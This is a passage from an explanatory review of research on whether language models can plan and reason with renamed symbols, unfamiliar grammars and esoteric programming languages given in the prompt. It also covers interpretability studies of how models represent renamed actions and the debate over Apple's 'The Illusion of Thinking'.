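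Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains of thought and found that it consistently identified four of the eight renamed puzzles and never identified the other four. It recognised Sokoban, for example, by working out from the rules alone that the task was about pushing boxes around a grid.

| Puzzle | Identified after renaming? | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
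| Blocksworld | Yes | 34 | 31 |
| Floortile | Yes | 25 | 18 |
| Sokoban | Yes | 15 | 14 |
| Transport | Yes | 30 | 34 |
| *Total for these four* | | *104* | *97* |
| Childsnack | No | 44 | 40 |
| Miconic | No | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | No | 16 | 15 |
| Spanner | No | 45 | 44 |
| *Total for these four* | | *141* | *134* |

Gemini's net loss was seven tasks in each group, or 7% of its successes on the puzzles it identified and 5% on those it did not. If Gemini withstood renaming because it identified the puzzles, it should have lost many more tasks in the second group. The equal totals are partly a coincidence, because a gain of four tasks in Transport offset part of a loss of seven in Floortile. But Gemini lost no more than four tasks on any unidentified puzzle, so the conclusion does not depend on the totals.

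This is good evidence that Gemini can solve a puzzle written in random strings without identifying it by name, but weaker evidence that it works only from the stated rules. It may have recognised more puzzles than it mentioned in its chain of thought, or used a general method without connecting it to a particular puzzle. For instance, Miconic is about a lift that carries passengers between floors, and a model that has learned to solve delivery problems could treat it as another one. Both solved examples in the prompt were also about moving objects from place to place. Childsnack and Spanner mostly require repeating a short series of actions, which may make them easy to solve under any names.

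All eight puzzles were public before the test, so even the unidentified ones may have been in the training data. The test used existing rules with new tasks and names, so the results could reflect either retrieval of a learned procedure or rule application, as defined in the first section.

To solve the puzzle, a model that recognised it would still have to keep track of hundreds of arrangements described in strings it had never seen, and choose a legal move in each. Those descriptions are intermediate propositions that its training data almost certainly did not contain.

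Other models can work out what renamed words mean but still fail to plan with them. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) first replaced the names in Blocksworld with random English words. Accuracy fell from 89% to 56% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 92% to 44% for OpenAI's o4-mini. They then used reinforcement learning to train a small model to invent vocabularies that make other models' plans fail. These vocabularies lowered R1's accuracy further, to 33%, and o4-mini's to 40%. On an easy task about fetching a key to unlock a door, R1's accuracy dropped from 83% to 14%. Obadinma and Zhu used a conventional solver to confirm that every renamed task still had a solution.

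Next, the researchers asked R1 to guess the ordinary meaning of each invented name, using a task in which an agent walks to an object on a grid. It guessed most of them correctly, even in vocabularies where it had failed to solve the tasks. When they rewrote the tasks using its guesses, R1 solved most of them.

So R1 had the information it needed to recognise the task but used it poorly while planning. This shows that success under renaming requires more than recognition, and that R1 depended heavily on familiar words. The invented vocabularies are a worst case, because training selected them for causing failures. The models were also well behind the current best, and nobody has published the same attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

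### Misleading words compared with random strings

Random strings may be easier for a model to use than English words. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) compared the two using 35 games, including versions of chess, checkers and Pac-Man, with rules written in a formal logic language. The models read the rules and five moves, then had to list every fact about the resulting position, which did not require planning. The researchers replaced the names with random strings, numbered labels such as "term1", or everyday nouns such as "chair" and "forest".

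| Model | Original names | Random strings | Numbered labels | Everyday nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4% | 64.3% | 58.3% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 41.1% | 42.7% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The table gives the share of positions that each model got completely right. Everyday nouns were the hardest for all four models. Świechowski and colleagues suggest that the nouns' usual meanings interfere with the rules, that models mix up the numbered labels because they look so alike, and that random strings avoid both problems.

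They describe the overall effect of renaming as mild, which is reasonable for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But GPT-OSS kept only about a fifth of its successes with random strings and almost none with nouns. The effect also grows with the number of moves. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, numbered labels lowered the success rate by 9 percentage points after one move and 18 after ten, as one would expect if renaming makes a mistake slightly more likely at each step.

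o1-preview showed the opposite order, doing better with misleading words than with random strings. The game results are better evidence because all the versions used the same formal language and the researchers made the renamed versions themselves.

The ordinary meanings of words can also cause mistakes when the names are unchanged. Because of a gap in the written rules of a game called *farmers*, a player who buys one kind of goods loses any other kind. The Gemini models kept the other goods, as common sense suggests, so they gave the wrong position. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the rules contained mistakes, it found the gap. It could read the rules accurately but did not always follow them when they conflicted with common sense.

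Debnath and colleagues found that replacing some of the names lowers accuracy, but less than replacing all of them. They gave Qwen 2.5-72B, which is not a reasoning model, 40 Blocksworld tasks and replaced a growing share of the action and property names with meaningless ones. It solved 67.5% with no names replaced, 47.5% with half replaced and 40% with all replaced. With so few tasks, only the overall fall is reliable. No standard model had reached 5% on PlanBench, and the 40% here is probably so much higher because many of the tasks were very short. Half of the Blocksworld tasks in the pool they came from needed four moves or fewer, and a few needed none.

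### Longer chains for unfamiliar names

Models often write more when the names are unfamiliar, which can make a test misleading. In the first section's experiment with invented logical operators, GPT-4o averaged 187 tokens on five-operation chains of XOR and 357 when the same operation was called ZENT, with equal accuracy.

Rao and colleagues at first limited each answer to 256 tokens, and GPT-4o scored 98% on XOR but 44% on ZENT. The limit had cut off its working on ZENT, which made it look unable to reason with a new name. When they raised the limit to 2,048 tokens, its ZENT score rose to 100%.

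The reasoning model o3-mini showed the same pattern. It solved every problem with a chain of five operations, but used an average of 227 tokens with the standard operators and 630 with the less familiar ones. Some of that difference comes from the logic itself, since the two groups contain different operators.

These results fit the recombination hypothesis, because a model that can't rely on a familiar word has to look up the new word's definition and write out what follows from it.

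Planning puzzles need far more text. Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more tokens on renamed tasks than on ordinary ones, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. It may therefore have failed some tasks because it ran out of tokens, as GPT-4o did on a much smaller scale.

More space for reasoning would probably not have helped DeepSeek-R1 with the invented vocabularies, because it had mostly stopped checking its work rather than run out of space to do so. On the grid task, its chains averaged about 61 self-corrections, such as "wait", with ordinary names, but about four with the vocabularies on which it failed most often.

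Token counts also cannot show how a model uses the extra text. It might apply the new definitions directly, or translate the puzzle back into familiar words before solving it. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) investigates this by examining the internals of QwQ-32B, a small open model that typically writes 15,000 to 20,000 tokens when it solves a renamed Blocksworld task.

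## What changes inside a model as it works with renamed symbols?

In a Blocksworld puzzle with misleading words, a model has to treat "attack" as the name for picking up a block, although its weights link the word to violence. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* tracks the model's representations of such words (the internal activity that encodes them) over thousands of tokens of reasoning. In QwQ-32B, the representations of different names for the same action become similar. It is less clear how much this helps the model solve the puzzles, because the measured effects are small.

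### Twenty vocabularies for one puzzle

The researchers wrote 300 four-block puzzles in 15 vocabularies: PlanBench's original misleading words and 14 new sets. QwQ solved 96% of the puzzles in ordinary words. Its accuracy in the new vocabularies ranged from 5% to 48%, apart from one made of random strings, where it reached 65%. The researchers also scored the model on five extra vocabularies. Here are some of the results:

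| Words for pick up, put down, stack, unstack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |
| open, close, connect, disconnect | 5% |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 7% |
| prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14% |
| chop, serve, season, taste | 27% |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast (the original) | 33% |
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
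| tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 65% |

They conclude that related words, such as gardening terms, are harder for the model to separate from their usual meanings. Most of the table fits this conclusion, and "release" for pick up and "grasp" for put down nearly reverse the correct meanings. But usual meanings can't be the only difficulty, because the model did no better with invented words like "flixate" than with "attack".

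The random strings were easy for a different reason. QwQ recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld and translated the strings back into ordinary actions, using only about 2,000 tokens, far fewer than usual. The researchers suspect its training data included some version of the renamed puzzle, but QwQ could also have recognised the puzzle from its rules, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did with Sokoban. The researchers saw no such recognition with the other vocabularies and left the random strings out of the analysis that follows.

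### Extracting the representation of an action

To find how the model represents "attack" at a given point in its chain of thought, the researchers search the preceding 100 tokens for every mention of the word, which the tokenizer splits into "att" and "ack". They record one layer's activity at those two tokens and the token just before them, then average over all the mentions in a batch of chains. The result is a vector, written *r*(*a*, *N*) for action *a* in vocabulary *N*.

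This vector still contains a lot that has nothing to do with the action's role, so they process it in two steps:

*c*(*a*, *N*) = *r*(*a*, *N*) − the average of *r*(*b*, *N*) over all four actions *b*

*m*(*a*) = the average of *c*(*a*, *N*) over all vocabularies *N*

The first step, centring, removes what the four actions in a vocabulary have in common. The second step should cancel whatever is specific to "attack" or "illuminate" and leave their shared meaning, which is picking up a block.

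As the chains of thought grew longer, the model's representations of the same action in different vocabularies became more similar. The similarity levelled off at about 7,000 tokens, around when the model typically stopped examining single actions and started trying to build sequences of them. In the deeper layers, the representations clustered by role, regardless of the words used.

The researchers also report that different actions became increasingly dissimilar, which they take as a sign that the model actively distinguishes them. But centring largely guarantees this result. The four centred vectors add up to zero, so a vector that moves towards the average for its own action must move away from the other three averages taken together.

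QwQ's representations also shifted in this way when it solved puzzles in ordinary words, so the shift is not just a response to strange names. Four other models showed the same shift. One of them, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, solved only 8% of the puzzles in the original misleading words, so a model can develop these shared representations and still fail nearly every time.

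### The base model adapts too

QwQ was built from a base model trained to predict text but not to reason at length. When the researchers gave this base model reasoning chains that QwQ had written, its representations converged in much the same way, but slightly more slowly.

This suggests that reasoning training did not create the ability to adapt. The training may help mainly by getting the model to write thousands of tokens about how the actions work, which gives the adaptation time to happen. However, the base model was reading QwQ's exploration of the puzzle, and the experiment does not show that the base model could have written anything as useful or acted on what it read. The researchers tried to improve the base model's own solutions by altering its representations, but the model broke down on such long texts.

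### Injecting, replacing and subtracting representations

A representation can change without affecting the answer, so the researchers intervened in three ways. First, they took representations from about 7,000 tokens into successful chains and injected them much earlier, between tokens 1,500 and 2,500, on 100 other puzzles. Wherever the model mentioned an action or a condition, they replaced its activity *h* with

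⅔*h* + ⅓*v*

where *v* is the late representation, and rescaled the result to the original length of *h*. The table shows the average change in accuracy across 14 vocabularies, in percentage points:

| Layer | *v* from the same vocabulary | *v* averaged across vocabularies |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +1.6 | +1.8 |
| 30 | +0.6 | +1.4 |
| 40 | +0.6 | +1.4 |
| 50 | +0.4 | +0.9 |

These gains are at most one or two extra puzzles in a hundred. Three of the eight are statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but none would be after a standard correction for running eight tests. The paper highlights a rise from 33% to 43% with the original misleading words, which is the best result from four layers for one of the most responsive vocabularies. All eight averages are positive, and the vectors averaged across vocabularies did better at every layer, which is mildly encouraging.

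Injecting random vectors lowered accuracy slightly at layer 20 but raised it in roughly the first ten layers. Early layers probably still carry the ordinary meaning of "attack", so noise there may help by weakening a misleading association. The researchers also injected real representations into the wrong actions, for instance giving "pick up" the vector for "stack". This lowered accuracy in the middle layers, as expected, but from layer 30 onwards it helped about as much as the correct vectors did. The researchers suggest that all the action vectors share some useful structure. Although they ran this test on fewer layers and vocabularies, it makes the gains in later layers weak evidence that the model uses each action's particular role.

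In the second test, the researchers replaced the model's activity for each action and condition between tokens 2,000 and 4,000 with a vector built from the averages across vocabularies. The model did better when each action received its own vector than when they shuffled the vectors among the actions, which is stronger evidence that the averages contain information about each role. But the model remained reasonably accurate even when every action received the same vector, so much of the information it needs is evidently available elsewhere, perhaps in the surrounding words or the layers the researchers didn't change.

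Finally, they subtracted the adapted representations over the same stretch of text. Accuracy was 2.9 points lower than when they subtracted shuffled ones, with a margin of about 1.1 points. This result came from the better of two choices of layers; the other gave a difference of 2.3 points.

Together these tests suggest that the adapted representations contribute somewhat to QwQ's success, but they don't show that adaptation accounts for most of it. The interventions were crude and covered only a short part of each chain, so they may understate the importance of adaptation. All the tests used one model and one puzzle with four actions and fixed rules. Nobody has run the same tests on open-ended mathematics, where a model may have to introduce its own concepts.

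### Words on a grid

The method of tracking representations comes from Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a random walk through the grid, but not the grid itself. Each word in the walk was a neighbour of the one before, and the model had to predict a valid next word.

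With little context, the words' representations reflected their ordinary meanings. After enough of the walk, a two-dimensional plot of the representations looked like the grid. Park and colleagues measured the fit by adding up the squared distances between the representations of neighbouring words:

*E* = Σ *A<sub>ij</sub>* ‖*h<sub>i</sub>* − *h<sub>j</sub>*‖<sup>2</sup>

Here *h<sub>i</sub>* is the representation of word *i*, and *A<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 otherwise. *E* reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to climb quickly. They took this to mean that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to make predictions.

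Old meanings did not always disappear. When researchers arranged the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the two main directions of variation in the model's internal representations still showed the normal order, and the next two showed the scrambled one. Even so, the model learned to follow the scrambled order.

### A simpler explanation from copying

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that the model can do this task by copying. Each layer runs many attention operations side by side, called attention heads, and each head has its own weights. An induction circuit combines two kinds:

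1. A previous-token head copies information about each word into the position after it. If the text contains "apple bird", the position of "bird" now also records that "apple" came before.
2. In a later layer, an induction head starts from the latest word, say a new "apple", looks for positions that record "apple" as the previous word, and finds "bird". The model then predicts "bird".

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that such circuits underlie much of what models learn from a prompt. On the grid, every word that has followed "apple" is its neighbour, so copying any of those words when "apple" appears again gives a valid answer. Disabling the 32 strongest induction heads cut accuracy from about 90% to 40%, and disabling the 32 strongest previous-token heads cut it to 30%. Disabling 32 random heads left it at about 85%.

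Removing the previous-token heads destroyed the grid pattern, but removing the induction heads did not. Arditi explains that previous-token heads mix each word's representation with the previous word's, which is always a neighbour on the grid. Adding the average of its neighbours to each of 16 random vectors is enough to make a plot of them look like a grid. So the pattern could be a by-product of copying rather than a map that the model uses. This does not explain why the grid appears only late in the text, since previous-token heads work from the start.

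Some of the convergence in QwQ could have a similar source. Words for the same action appear in similar sentences, and the researchers' measurements include the token before each word. The researchers also found that "stack" and "unstack" had similar representations. In the renamed prompts, both actions involve two objects while the others involve one, so the similarity may partly reflect the grammar around the words. The shuffled controls suggest that the surrounding words don't explain all of the convergence, but the margins are small.

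Copying and a wider sense of structure may also work together. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks from a grid and a ring in one prompt and found both shapes in Llama's representations, in separate directions. Adding a single "grid minus ring" vector shifted the model's predictions 45% of the way towards the grid, while random vectors and vectors made from shuffled labels had almost no effect. They also inserted activity from a grid prompt into a ring prompt, which raised the probability of grid neighbours that the ring prompt had never shown together. This result is weaker evidence because the grid prompt probably had shown them together.

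### Representations that the model cannot use

Even an accurate internal map may not help a model much with another task. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave models a random walk followed by examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two squares below it. The models then had to apply the rule to a new word.

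Four open models encoded the grid but did badly on the task, with at most about 40% accuracy on the small grid. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some scored above 75%. So they could often learn the rule from examples, but had trouble using a layout they had only inferred. Lepori and colleagues call such representations "inert".

Reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models tested scored almost perfectly when the prompt included the coordinates. The models could in principle have gotten the same help by writing down the layout in their chain of thought, but they did not do this reliably. Suppressing the chain of thought consistently lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy and sometimes raised that of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

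### Copying symbols through a chain of thought

An induction circuit can copy symbols that never appeared together in training. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, trained tiny transformers on random sequences that contained a repeated segment. A two-layer model suddenly learned to continue the repeat, even with longer segments and different symbol frequencies than in training. A one-layer model learned only which symbols were common. The circuit needs two layers because the second layer uses the first layer's output.

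With 50 induction heads disabled, larger models still did well on simple language tasks in ordinary words, but did much worse when arbitrary symbols replaced the names or categories. Familiar words may let a model still rely on stored associations, while with new symbols it has to work out from the prompt what each one stands for.

Written reasoning depended on these heads whether the problems used ordinary names or arbitrary symbols. Song and colleagues tested school word problems from GSM8K and a version with random numbers and strings like "@%" in place of the names of people and objects. The prompts included ten worked solutions.

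| Model and problems | Intact | 250 induction heads removed | 250 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, ordinary names | 59% | 1% | 50% |
| Llama 2 70B, symbols | 87% | 10% | 76% |
| Llama 3 70B, ordinary names | 89% | 51% | 87% |
| Llama 3 70B, symbols | 96% | 51% | 94% |

Scores on the problems with symbols are higher partly because those problems came from only 12 templates. With 150 induction heads removed, Llama 3 70B solved 86% of the ordinary problems but only 61% of those with symbols, so familiar names somewhat reduced the effect of removing the heads.

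Song and colleagues suggest that chain-of-thought reasoning depends on these heads to copy earlier results into later steps. That would fit the "zib" and "wog" example in the first section, where attention fetches "llap" from the line above. But the heads may also copy numbers from the question or the format of the worked solutions, and the experiment does not separate these uses.

### From words to roles

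Ordinary copying fails when the answer depends on a pattern rather than on particular words. Suppose a prompt contains "sun box sun" and "tree car tree", followed by "milk rock". The next word should be "milk", but "rock" has not appeared before, so an induction circuit has nothing to copy.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how Llama 3 70B solves such problems, which it does 95% of the time after two examples. They found three groups of heads that work in sequence:

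- In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the words within each example. At the second "sun", they find the matching word and pass on its position instead of the word itself. The result acts as a variable, "A", for whatever came first.
- In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* continue the pattern of variables and predict that the next one is "A".
- In later layers, *retrieval heads* look up which word is "A" in the unfinished example and return "milk".

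To test the first two groups, Yang and colleagues copied the heads' activity between prompts with different rules, ABA and ABB, in which the examples ended in the same words. This shifted the model's answers towards those the other rule would give. To test the retrieval heads, they copied activity between prompts that had the same rule but swapped the two words of the unfinished example, and the answers shifted towards the other word. Disabling heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, whereas almost all the control heads had to be disabled to have the same effect. The symbolic induction heads were mostly different from ordinary induction heads, with a correlation of only 0.13 between the two scores.

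This is good evidence for the recombination hypothesis on a simple task, since the model applies the same operation to words chosen at random. However, the variables keep some trace of the original words, which might help explain why changing names can still reduce accuracy. The task also needs only a short pattern and no written steps, so the result does not show that models use the same heads to plan with renamed actions.

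Models do not always learn to work this way. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small models from scratch on similar patterns. They swapped the internal representation of "A" for that of "B" and counted how often the answer changed to match the other rule. The answer almost never changed this way in models trained on 200 examples, but always did in models trained on 100,000. When every word could play either role in training, the answer changed 98% of the time. When each word always played the same role, it almost never changed, because the models could learn which word went with which role.

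The data mattered much more than the kind of network. Even networks without attention showed similar signs of abstraction, and the small transformers applied the rule using a different internal method from Llama's.

These results support the earlier explanation that models failed on new pairs of operations in DataAlchemy because the training data let them ignore the second instruction. They are evidence against the idea that too much repetition caused the failures. In Li and Webb's experiments, models with small vocabularies first solved the task without abstract roles, then developed them when training continued long after the models had become accurate.

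## Can reasoning models apply a grammar or rule book they first meet in the prompt?

Renamed planning puzzles keep a structure that models may already know, and the word patterns in the previous section were only three words long. A stricter test is to give a model new rules in the prompt and have it work out what follows from them. Reasoning models usually pass when there are few rules and the answer takes few steps, but they do worse with more rules or more steps. Researchers disagree about whether models fail because they can't follow unfamiliar rules, or only because longer work gives them more chances to make a mistake.

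### Checking a string against a grammar

Petty, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RELIC*, generated random context-free grammars and asked models whether a given string belonged to the language. A context-free grammar is a list of rules for building strings of words. This one has six rules:

- S → A B
- A → C A
- A → dax
- B → fep
- C → dax
- C → wug

The capital letters are placeholders. To build a string, start with S and keep replacing placeholders, using any rule that has the placeholder on its left, until only words remain. The language is the set of all strings this process can produce.

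To check whether "wug dax fep" is in the language, one can start from the single words and record which placeholders can produce each part of the string:

| Part of the string | Split | Placeholders that can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| wug | – | C |
| dax | – | A, C |
| fep | – | B |
| wug dax | wug + dax | A, using A → C A |
| dax fep | dax + fep | S, using S → A B |
| wug dax fep | wug + dax fep | None |
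| wug dax fep | wug dax + fep | S, using S → A B |

The string is in the language because S can produce all of it. "Dax wug fep" has the same words but is not in the language, because no placeholder can produce "dax wug" or "wug fep".

Each row of the table is an intermediate proposition, and the rows for longer parts of the string depend on those for shorter ones. As with the reordered cups, a model with a fixed number of layers can't fill in the whole table without writing out intermediate steps once the string is long enough.

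A string of *ℓ* words has (*ℓ*<sup>3</sup> − *ℓ*)/6 splits to check, which is 4 for three words, 165 for ten and 20,825 for fifty. A solver may have to compare each split with every rule, so a fifty-word string and 500 rules could take about ten million comparisons. The standard method therefore takes time proportional to *Gℓ*<sup>3</sup>, where *G* is the number of rules. Petty and colleagues estimate that the number of steps a transformer has to write grows in proportion to *G* and to a power of *ℓ* between 1.7 and 6.

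### Guessing when the work gets long

The test used 200 grammars, each with fewer than 500 rules that join two placeholders, and strings of up to 50 words. The grammars were almost certainly new to the models, since even five placeholders and five words allow more than 10<sup>42</sup> possible grammars.

Of eight models tested in spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 did best, with 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.1 mini got 63%, o4-mini 59%, and the other five between 48% and 54%. Most did well on small grammars and short strings, but accuracy dropped quickly somewhere between 5 and 15 words. No model beat chance on grammars with close to 500 joining rules. o3's accuracy fell by about 24 percentage points with each tenfold increase in joining rules.

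In one successful case, GPT-4.1 mini considered all four ways to split a five-word string, then showed that the grammar could produce the string by using the same rule three times in a row. This is rule application as the first section defines it, because the model could only have got those rules from the prompt. It may still have learned the general method in training, since computer science courses teach it.

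On longer strings, the GPT-4.1 models mostly stopped using this method. Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the models' written reasoning, and the share of responses that followed the rules peaked on short strings, then fell quickly as the models guessed instead. GPT-5's labels matched human labels on 83% of 62 sampled responses. A small DeepSeek model correctly rejected one string, but its reason was that the string did not contain the word "t27", which was not in the grammar.

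The models' chains peaked early, at roughly a tenth of the token limit, and then became shorter as the strings got longer, when they should have kept growing. The same happened with o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI hides these models' full chains, so the researchers infer that they also switched to guessing. The researchers call this "quiet quitting". A solver can sometimes reject a string after a few words, so a short chain is not always a guess, but accuracy was also falling, which makes guessing the likelier explanation.

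Neither hypothesis from the first section predicts this behavior. The model can apply a valid method to rules it has never seen, but stops using it when the work gets long. That could be a tendency learned in training rather than a limit on what the model can do, and newer models may not share it.

### Linguistics problems in disguise

Problems from linguistics olympiads are closer to real language. They give school students phrases in an unfamiliar language, with translations, and ask them to translate others. A model may already know the language, so for *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewrote 82 UK Linguistics Olympiad problems by consistently swapping letters.

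Experts wrote constraints for each problem so that the swaps would not destroy the patterns students need. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" is -siz after *e* or *i*, -suz after *o* or *u*, -süz after *ö* or *ü*, and -sız after *a* or *ı*. The rewritten versions keep each pair of vowels together but may swap one pair for another.

The best models scored about 59% on the original problems, but the highest score on the rewritten ones was GPT-5's 48%. Accuracy fell most on problems about languages with plenty of training text, such as Japanese and Italian, where it dropped by almost 60 percentage points. This is good evidence that the models had been using what they already knew of those languages. GPT-4o translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh even when the prompt left out the examples needed to work out the answer. Memorised answers do not explain the whole drop,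 because accuracy fell similarly on five problems that the olympiad had not yet published online.

Strange spelling also makes the problems harder for people. In a trial with 172 people and six of the easier problems, those who got a rewritten version scored 5.7 points lower. Reasoning models lost 5.8 points on the same problems. A small drop after rewriting is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on retrieval.

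These problems do not state the grammar, so a model can fail because it never finds the rules. When the researchers added an expert's guidance on solving two of the rewritten problems, the average score of four models rose from 66% to 76%. Finding the rules was evidently part of the difficulty, but two problems are too few to measure how much.

### Programming languages that few people use

A programming language's documentation does state all the rules. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on 80 short programming problems in five esoteric languages, which people invent mostly for fun. Brainfuck has eight commands, which mainly move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. Befunge-98 programs run in several directions across a grid, Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs look like plays.

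The top models solved all 80 problems in Python. In the esoteric languages, with the documentation in the prompt, the best score was 11%, which GPT-5.4 reached in Befunge-98 after seeing the results of running its code. Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap to the languages being outside the models' training distribution. But these languages are also difficult by design, as Sharma and Chopra acknowledge, so the comparison with Python doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty.

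A follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), makes it easier to separate them. It set the same problems in four of the languages, but let models edit files and run code any number of times. The table also shows how many projects on the code-sharing site GitHub are tagged with each language. Python has about 685,000.

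| Language | GitHub projects | GPT-5.4, one answer, no tools | GPT-5.4 with tools | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with tools | GPT-5.4 mini with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% | 70% | 21% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5% | 100% | 80% | 14% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 99% | 15% | 6% |

The languages were just as rare in the second test, so rarity alone cannot explain why GPT-5.4 failed in the first. Rarity also doesn't explain which language was hardest, since Brainfuck is by far the most common of the four, yet five of the six models tested did worst, or tied for worst, on it.

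Brainfuck is hard because even simple tasks need long programs, and the programmer has to remember what each memory cell contains. The best models mostly avoided writing it directly. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated a 24,500-byte Brainfuck program, which passed every test.

When the researchers banned such generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Opus solved 27 instead of 64. Python lets a model name each memory cell and reuse code it has already tested, so the model has less to keep track of. Writing down the state in a chain of thought helps similarly.

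These models partly turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one, but the generators still had to follow Brainfuck's rules exactly. Describing the strategy in the prompt was also not enough for weaker models. Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without the description. With a small library of Python functions for generating code, it solved 64.

### The dispute over The Illusion of Thinking

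The best-known evidence that reasoning models fail to follow stated rules comes from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models on four puzzles that they could make larger step by step:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the model moves a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves.
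- In Checker Jumping, it swaps the red and blue checkers on a line by sliding and jumping.
- In River Crossing, it takes actors and their agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World is a version of Blocksworld.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. On Tower of Hanoi, the accuracy of reasoning models began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks. As in the grammar test, the models wrote less as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, even though they had tokens left.

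Shojaee and colleagues also put a solution method in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, so that the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. This surprised them, because following a method should be much easier than finding one. But a supplied method only helps a model that does not already have one. The method for Tower of Hanoi is famous, and the models may have worked out one for Checker Jumping too. The result therefore suggests that the main problem was carrying out the steps.

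*The Illusion of Thinking* required models to list every move, and *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) attributes their failures to this format. In the latter's preliminary test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and other models instead wrote a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, where the full solution is 32,767 moves long. They did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. However, that program is a standard textbook example, so a model can retrieve it without applying the rules. *The Illusion of Thinking* gives much the same reason for not allowing tools.

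The limit of 64,000 tokens does not explain the collapse at eight disks. A solution takes only 255 moves, and the first mistake typically came after about 40 moves, far short of the limit. The limit could matter for the largest puzzles, because the models were asked to list every move in the chain of thought and again in the answer. With 12 disks and roughly ten tokens per move, the two lists would take about 80,000 tokens.

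*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the original puzzles had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues have since restricted River Crossing to fewer than six pairs. They say their conclusion still holds because models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 crossings.

Another explanation is that small errors add up. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi test with shuffled labels, so a disk's number no longer showed its size and a memorised solution would not work. Models had to write the first moves of the solution, and their accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, in line with a formula for accumulating random errors. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves in a full solution, so even a constant error rate can look like a sudden collapse. A model that gets 99.5% of moves right would solve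 86% of five-disk puzzles but only 8% of nine-disk ones.

A constant error rate does not explain everything, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more than 100 moves right with 10 disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks. The larger puzzle may have led it to take shortcuts, as longer strings did in the grammar test.

OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were wrong because they came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He said models from GPT-5.5 onwards "do not suffer from this issue", but gave no data. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi, and newer models than those in Apple's study. It does not test Bubeck's claim, because the GPT-5 Pro model it includes is older than GPT-5.5.

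The planning results support him indirectly. In Corrêa and colleagues' test, models wrote valid plans of more than 200 moves without tools. Kambhampati accepts that newer models can handle longer problems, though unevenly, but thinks they have mostly learned from more examples instead of learning the algorithms. Giving a current model Apple's puzzles with shuffled labels would test both views, because memorised solutions could not easily explain success on long versions.

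### Rare rules compared with long sentences

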